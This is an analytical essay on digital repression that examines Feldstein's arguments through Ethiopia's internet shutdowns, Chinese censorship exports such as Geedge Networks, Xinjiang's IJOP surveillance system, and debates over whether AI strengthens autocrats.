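Reuters Institute's *Philippines* (2026) describes a package of Philippine bills, not yet in force as of June 2026, that would let the authorities order the removal of disinformation and fine or imprison publishers. A president like Duterte could use those powers to censor accurate reporting.

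### Ethiopia

Ethiopia's government could shut down the internet more easily than most because it owned the only provider, Ethio Telecom. The company still had no competitors in 2019, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that tracks shutdowns. In a country with many providers, officials have to instruct each one, and a private company may object or tell the public.

The monopoly also kept prices high. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) reports that Ethiopians had been paying an average of $85 a month for limited access, while better services in Kenya and Uganda cost less than $30. Expensive access may have made shutdowns less damaging for the government, since fewer businesses and households would have depended on the internet. By 2023 the digital rights group Access Now had recorded 24 shutdowns in Ethiopia since 2016. At least eight came during conflict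 or political instability, and another eight during protests.

When the internet was down, Ethiopian opposition groups passed on information about government abuses through physical networks and other means. Feldstein credits them with forcing a change of leadership in 2018, when Prime Minister Hailemariam Desalegn resigned and Abiy Ahmed replaced him. Feldstein told the congressional commission that shutdowns bring immediate results but don't suppress dissent in the medium to long term, citing Ethiopia and Sudan as examples. The Ethiopian case shows that a movement can win despite shutdowns, though they may have delayed the opposition's victory.

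For a while, the change of leadership brought more freedom of expression. The ruling party had released imprisoned bloggers shortly before Hailemariam resigned, and Abiy continued the releases. Freedom House noted in its report for 2018 that people censored themselves much less and flocked to social media. Abiy's government called freedom of expression a "foundational right", according to Garowe Online's *Ethiopia restores internet access following coup attempt*, but a year later, in June 2019, the whole country went offline. Around the same time, assassins killed top military officers and the president of the Amhara region in what the government called a failed coup.

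Ethiopia's federal government cut off internet service in the northern Tigray region when war broke out there in 2020, and service began to return only after a peace agreement in November 2022. In February 2023, the government blocked the major social media platforms nationwide after the Ethiopian Orthodox Church called for protests, and it repeatedly restricted internet access in Amhara and Oromia, as Freedom House documents.

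This sequence complicates Feldstein's claim that existing political repression is the main driver of digital repression. Abiy was loosening political controls when the shutdowns resumed. Other domestic causes, armed conflict and fear of unrest, seem to explain their timing better, and the telecoms monopoly he had inherited made them easy to impose.

In September 2026 war broke out again between the federal army and Tigrayan forces. Reuters' *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks detected an internet disruption in northern Ethiopia. By then Ethio Telecom had a private competitor, the much smaller Safaricom. Times of Suriname's *Internet restricted after fighting breaks out in Ethiopia*, which draws on BBC reporting, says that Ethio Telecom's services in Tigray had stopped completely while Safaricom's still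 worked. This is roughly consistent with Feldstein's emphasis on state ownership, and it suggests that even a small private network can limit a blackout. However, the authorities had not yet explained the outage, and damage from the fighting can't be ruled out.

### China as a supplier

Feldstein thinks domestic "push" factors matter more than the "pull" of Chinese supply. The push factors are leaders' incentives, the capacity of their security forces, the technology they already have and the country's political norms. Thailand and the Philippines fit this view easily, because Thai repression depends on Thai laws and royalist volunteers, and Duterte relied mainly on an American tool.

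Ethiopia is the harder case, because the Chinese company ZTE built most of its national telecoms network. Feldstein acknowledged in his testimony that this role let China shape the Ethiopian government's choices, partly by providing capabilities for surveillance and censorship. But he thought it was inaccurate to hold China responsible, since Israeli, Italian and German firms had sold the government spyware. In Addis Ababa he asked about China's role when he met Tekleberhan Woldearegay, a former director of the Information Network Security Agency, which carried out most of the repression. Tekleberhan said the agency had bought technology from Israel, Italy, Germany, America and China, and called the idea that it worked secretly with the Chinese "a completely false perception".

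He had an obvious motive to say so. The Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had independently documented the Israeli, Italian and German sales, but his denial of Chinese influence rests only on his word.

Pereira (2025), in *Digital Battleground*, is more critical of the relationship and argues that China's investments in Ethiopia provide a foundation for digital authoritarianism. The disagreement is easier to settle by considering each technique of repression separately. A state-owned company can shut down its network regardless of who made the equipment, and Ethiopia got much of its spyware from outside China. Chinese technology probably matters most for filtering and for monitoring traffic across a whole network.

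New evidence on filtering came in September 2025, when a leak exposed the internal files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells systems resembling China's Great Firewall. *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (Baumann, 2025) lists Ethiopia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Myanmar among the countries it supplied. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, and that researchers say the system served to detect and respond to social unrest. Ethiopia's shutdowns had begun years earlier, so Geedge can't have caused them. Its system could have given the government a more selective alternative, but if officials ordered the 2026 blackout in Tigray, they still found broad shutdowns useful.

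The leak also contains an unusually clear example of one supplier replacing another. Sandvine, a Canadian company, had provided Pakistan's monitoring system until it ended the contract under pressure from US sanctions. Geedge replaced it in 2023, building on Sandvine's hardware. Feldstein had already cited Sandvine's sales to Algeria and Uzbekistan, along with Oracle and the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, as evidence that firms in democracies willingly sell such tools. Pakistan still wanted a monitoring system after losing its Western supplier, as he would expect. But the sanctions might have achieved more if no Chinese company had been ready to replace Sandvine.

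Some of Feldstein's best evidence comes from outside the three case studies. He told the commission that Ghana and Botswana had bought Chinese surveillance systems for their cities but still had virtually no constraints on the internet. Egypt, which also bought Chinese surveillance technology, censored heavily. These countries had similar suppliers but different politics, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with the book's three countries.

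His testimony also includes evidence on the other side. Western companies avoid selling sensitive equipment to Zimbabwe because of sanctions, so Chinese firms gave its government tools it would otherwise have struggled to get. He also cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which goes beyond meeting an existing demand for a product.

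Data from Southeast Asia support the same conclusion. Myanmar was the region's poorest country in 2023, yet it can filter or shut down the internet almost as well as Singapore, the richest, and has a greater capability to monitor social media. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Measuring Digital Repression in Southeast Asia* (2025) attributes this to the regimes' need for political control. That need may explain why Myanmar's generals want these tools, but not how a poor country acquires them. Myanmar was one of Geedge's customers. Feldstein is probably right that domestic politics determines whether a government wants to repress people online, but foreign supply has more influence on how well it can do so.

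### China as a model

China can also influence other governments without selling them anything. Would-be authoritarians watch how China controls its citizens and learn from it, which Feldstein calls "parallel modeling." He thinks Chinese firms sell repressive technology mostly for economic reasons, not as part of a grand strategy to impose authoritarian values.

Parallel modelling is hard to prove because a government can copy an idea without buying anything that investigators could trace. Thai officials told Feldstein that they had no desire to go in China's direction, yet the Single Gateway would have given the junta central control over internet traffic similar to China's. The junta may have been copying China or extending Thailand's own long tradition of censorship. Public opposition in Thailand stopped the plan. Even clear evidence of copying would fit Feldstein's emphasis on domestic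 politics, because a foreign model appeals mainly to leaders who already want more control.

### What the choice of countries leaves out

All three countries were politically volatile, which made Espen Geelmuyden Rød wonder in his review about the consequences of digital repression in stable autocracies and mature democracies. Observers in Ethiopia can watch a protest, a shutdown and the opposition's response, but a stable autocracy may have no protests, and it's hard to tell whether people there are frightened, contented or unaware of what the censors have removed.

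The answer for Russia could differ from Feldstein's. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that President Putin has tightened control over internet providers so that people can still reach state-approved websites during shutdowns. If those sites include banks and shops, a shutdown would do much less economic damage, and concern about that damage would restrain Russia's government less than it restrains Thailand's.

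The United States, a mature democracy, still counts as "free" in the same Freedom House ratings, but its standing has fallen substantially. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) connects the decline with federal agencies' mass surveillance of online activists and the prosecution of journalists who covered protests against immigration enforcement. Americans can challenge such practices in independent courts and vote out the officials responsible. Feldstein's three cases offer little guidance on whether these protections are enough to keep people from censoring themselves.

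## How AI changes what autocrats can do

The governments of Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia relied mostly on prosecutions, disinformation and shutdowns, none of which requires AI. Feldstein nevertheless gave AI its own chapter, "How Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Are Transforming Repression". He had argued since 2019 that AI lets a ruler use fewer people to control a population.

### Three advantages for autocrats

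*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) lists three advantages of AI for autocrats: it eases their problems with the loyalty of the security forces, costs less than older surveillance methods, and works particularly well against challenges from outside the regime. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Feldstein, 2019) explains the reasoning more fully.

The loyalty argument starts from the principal-agent problem, the risk that those who carry out a ruler's orders will shirk, disobey or turn against him. A dictator needs police and soldiers to repress people, and has to give them weapons, money and organisation. They can use the same resources to overthrow him, so the more he relies on them, the more vulnerable he is. If software monitors camera footage and messages, he needs fewer agents, so fewer people can betray him.

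AI works better for watching people than for arresting them. "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem" (October 2026), by Jie (Jason) Lian, a research fellow at Harvard, examines this difference. According to the *Journal of Democracy*'s summary, "seeing is not enforcing", and a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. The few technicians who run a surveillance system may also be harder to replace than ordinary policemen, which would give them some power of their own.

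Feldstein argues that AI lowers the cost of repression by reducing the labour it requires. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had informants equal to about 1% of the population. At that rate, Xinjiang, with roughly 21 million people, would need 210,000. Software can run continuously and examine far more messages than officers can. Feldstein adds that it can also reduce the need for force, because people who believe an algorithm will report any critical message have a strong reason to conform. Since this effect depends on belief, even a system that works poorly may frighten people until they learn how poorly it works.

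The argument about outside challenges rests on a change in how autocrats lose power. Coups accounted for 48.6% of their exits between 1946 and 1988 but only 13% between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and election defeats became the most common causes. Rulers therefore have more reason to worry about crowds and voters, and AI is well suited to monitoring large numbers of people.

Feldstein describes how a one-party regime might use AI to prevent protests. Officials collect social media posts and use commercial spyware to get into encrypted chat groups. They use this data to build profiles of activists and map their networks. An algorithm then searches the data for people inclined to dissent and for signs of an imminent protest, and the police detain a selected few. If a crowd forms anyway, phone data and cameras show where it is, so officers can break it up while it is small. Before an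 election, the same regime could use AI to find influencers worth co-opting, tailor false messages to particular groups and forge videos of its opponents.

Russia later did something similar with cameras. In a 2023 interview with Feldstein, J.J. Gould recounts a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, which found that facial recognition had helped the police arrest hundreds of people. At first the police used it to identify people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began using it to stop protesters on their way to demonstrations.

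The arguments about loyalty and outside challenges are in some tension. If coups now remove few autocrats, a ruler gains less by depending on fewer soldiers. Feldstein could answer that a revolt may succeed because soldiers refuse to fire, so their loyalty still matters. But AI surveillance doesn't help much at that point, since the ruler still needs the soldiers to fire.

Feldstein seems to have kept most of the argument after 2019. He repeated to Gould the points about cost and outside challenges, but mentioned loyalty only briefly, as one of the "political risks" of relying on security forces. The book mainly changes the argument by adding a condition about state capacity. He told USIP that the book describes digital technology as transformative in highly repressive states with capable security or intelligence agencies, and much less effective elsewhere.

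Rød found the reason for a separate AI chapter unclear, since AI and big data are already part of current repression. Feldstein's own earlier work supports this objection. In the 2019 paper where he lists the three advantages, he calls AI one component of a broader system, relevant to surveillance, censorship, disinformation and cyberattacks. A separate chapter makes AI look like a sixth category, or like something that belongs to the future. The best defence of the chapter is that it lets Feldstein consider how much of the work in every category still needs people. But he could have done that in the case studies too, for example when discussing the police cameras in Manila.

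### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the most extreme example of AI combined with older forms of repression. By the time of Feldstein's January 2019 article, the authorities had put an estimated one million or more Muslims, mostly Uighurs, in re-education camps. They had also divided communities into a grid, and in targeted districts tens of thousands of agents worked from police stations a few hundred feet apart.

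A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) supplies these agents with targets. It combines footage from cameras, many of which have facial recognition, and data from devices that detect nearby phones and laptops. It also takes in number plates and identity card details from checkpoints, and health, banking and legal records. Algorithms search this data for patterns that might indicate a threat. The police may indefinitely detain anyone the system flags. Feldstein thought the system was probably producing many false matches.

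Xinjiang reportedly budgeted $27 million for security-related investment projects in 2015, and over $1 billion for the first three months of 2017 alone. Feldstein argues that a comparable system without AI would have cost more, but he gives no estimate. He may be right about the cost per person watched. Still, Xinjiang is poor evidence that AI lets a ruler do without a large security force, because the authorities there used both. The technology made the police more effective, but flagging people in a database would have done little harm without police to act on it.

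*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP and Russia's Sfera with AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected the features to differ sharply between types of regime. These included turning administrative records over to law enforcement, and users failing to follow the procedures meant to keep a human in control. The comparison covers only six systems and depends on public information about secretive projects, so it can't show how common the features are.

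### How many governments use AI surveillance

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) introduced Feldstein's index of countries that use AI surveillance. He updated it in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 of 176 | 97 of 179 |
| Smart or safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
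| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

Smart policing means using data analysis to direct officers or predict crime. For the 2019 version, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources, country by country. They included a country if they found good evidence that the technology was present, and accepted weaker sources such as blog posts only when other sources confirmed them. They left out countries such as Angola, Belarus and Hungary because the evidence was circumstantial. The 2022 version covers state surveillance in public places, but excludes private uses and automated passport gates at airports.

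The share of countries in the index rose from 43% in 2019 to 54% in 2022, but some of the increase may be due to how the index was compiled. A government that only monitored social media could be included in 2022 but not in 2019, and more reporting was available for the later edition.

A country's presence in the index doesn't show that its government represses anyone, because Feldstein didn't try to separate lawful from unlawful uses and didn't measure how much surveillance each government carried out. In 2019, 51% of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Military spending predicted adoption better than regime type did, since forty of the fifty biggest military spenders had the technology. Feldstein concluded that whether officials use it for repression depends most on the quality of a country's governance, including its human rights record and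 independent institutions.

The index may not even show that a system works. The 2022 version's description refers both to governments that have "acquired" the technology and to countries "actively using" it, which are different things. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that a minister had boasted of a smart city in Phuket that might track tourists with wristbands, but the project turned out to provide free Wi-Fi. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) gives further examples. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment "security theater". These are mostly failures to improve public safety, though, and cameras that don't reduce burglary could still help the police identify people at a rally.

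### Whether cheap AI can make up for weak agencies

Feldstein told USIP in 2021 that weaker states, such as Bangladesh and Uganda, lack disciplined forces, coherent command structures and trained people who can "analyze, interpret and act on relevant information". Without such people, a government may collect a great deal of data but get little use from it.

In a less reassuring essay from September 2026, Feldstein and Shreya Joshi argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, because agents can search private messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people can by hand. As the cost of running advanced models falls, these tools become affordable for lower-capacity countries. They call this the "democratization" of repression.

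Feldstein and Joshi also say that AI was used mainly by a small number of repressive states in 2021. This seems inconsistent with Feldstein's own index, which had listed AI surveillance in at least 75 countries two years earlier. They probably mean serious use for repression, which the index doesn't measure. If so, the index can't be used to track how quickly that use has spread.

Cheaper AI helps with analysis, because a government that could never have trained a thousand analysts can now have a model read intercepted messages, summarise them and pick out names. Interpretation is harder to automate, because somebody still has to judge whether a joke about a general is evidence of a plot. Acting on the information requires officers who will go to the right address, arrest the right person and not sell the target a warning. Software doesn't create such officers, though it might help a ruler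 supervise his existing ones, but only if somebody disciplined checks the results.

Analysis also requires usable data. Feldstein says surveillance projects have disappointed partly because expertise is scarce and systems don't work together. He mentions a smart city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years because of legal and logistical problems, which a cheaper AI model would not have solved.

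The capacity limit still seems to hold for surveillance that ends in an arrest, though it has weakened. It holds much less well for disinformation and online harassment, which do harm without any police follow-up. A few officials can use a generative AI model to write abuse in a language they don't speak, then send it to thousands of people. This matters most for exiles, whom a government usually can't arrest. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) argues that repressive governments are misusing American technology to repress people abroad, and that frontier AI companies should help curb this. This remedy differs from controlling camera exports because a company that runs its own model can close a user's account. It can't do that when a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

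### Mistakes that better software can't remove

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies because autocrats face no oversight. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the most specific objection. It accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and faster in the short run, but argues that AI can't reliably predict who will become a threat.

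A system that predicts threats estimates the probability that each person is one, and officials must decide how high it has to be before they act. If they set the threshold high, they miss real threats, but setting it low means punishing more innocent people along with the additional opponents they catch, which can provoke a backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma", and it is especially severe because real threats are rare.

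Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a city has a million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests.

| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| High threshold | 500 | 500 | 999 |
| Better software | 900 | 100 | 999 |

At the low threshold, the system flags only 1% of innocent people, but that is still eleven innocent people for every organiser it catches. At the high threshold, it misses half the organisers.

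Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China's government responds by swinging between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials on keeping order, so the officials target many people and manipulate the figures they report. Citizens adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. When people become angry enough, Beijing intervenes and loosens controls, and later the cycle begins again.

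Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the end of "zero covid". For nearly three years, local officials rigidly enforced lockdowns. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and many people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the authorities no forbidden words to punish. On 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions. They also cite China's algorithm registry. Since March 2022, major platforms whose recommendations could affect public opinion have had to file details of their systems with the internet regulator and update the filings when the systems change. They take this as a sign of a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate.

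This evidence is weaker than the theory. China did use risk scores, in an app that rated people's likelihood of exposure to the virus and controlled their access to public places. But Beijing abandoned a public health policy under economic strain, which is different from adjusting a system that predicts dissent. The registry shows that officials care about how algorithms behave, but they would have reason to care even if they had found settings that suited them.

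The best reply to Anastasopoulos and Lian is that a dilemma can become less severe even if it never goes away. In the last row of the table, better software catches as many organisers as the low threshold did, with a tenth of the false alarms. Officials still have to choose a threshold, but they give up much less by choosing. Informants and policemen make both kinds of mistake too, so a ruler only needs AI to do better than they did. He can also respond to a doubtful case by watching the person more closely instead of making an arrest. And some governments don't much mind punishing innocent people. China detained huge numbers of people in Xinjiang, where minorities had little means of forcing it to ease its repression.

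The reply is less convincing if repression spoils the data. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that it does, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so AI systems have less useful information to learn from. In an experiment using data on censorship in China, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more earlier censorship and repression. This extends Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, an older problem, to machines. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) points out that authoritarian governments already run secret opinion polls because they want to know what citizens think without letting citizens learn what others think.

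Newer models may partly avoid Yang's problem, because a model trained on text written in freer countries could recognise criticism without many local examples. It would have more trouble detecting dissent when protesters hold up blank sheets of paper or citizens say nothing.

### What activists gain

Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI also helps people organise, resist and expose corruption, and that autocrats now find it far harder to govern in secret. In Hungary, exposure of state corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped defeat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office.

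These examples show that digital technology can still help an opposition win, but the essay describes the use of phones, social media and independent channels in them, not AI. In 2021, Feldstein had used Bangladesh as one of his examples of a state too weak to get much from digital repression. Its government's fall is consistent with that judgement, but doesn't show whether cheap AI would have saved a government with the same police.

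Activists can use AI to translate testimony or search leaked documents, and falling costs help them as well as the police. But even with cheaper models, governments have an advantage in finding individual people, because they can feed the software bank records, phone locations and identity databases that activists usually can't get.
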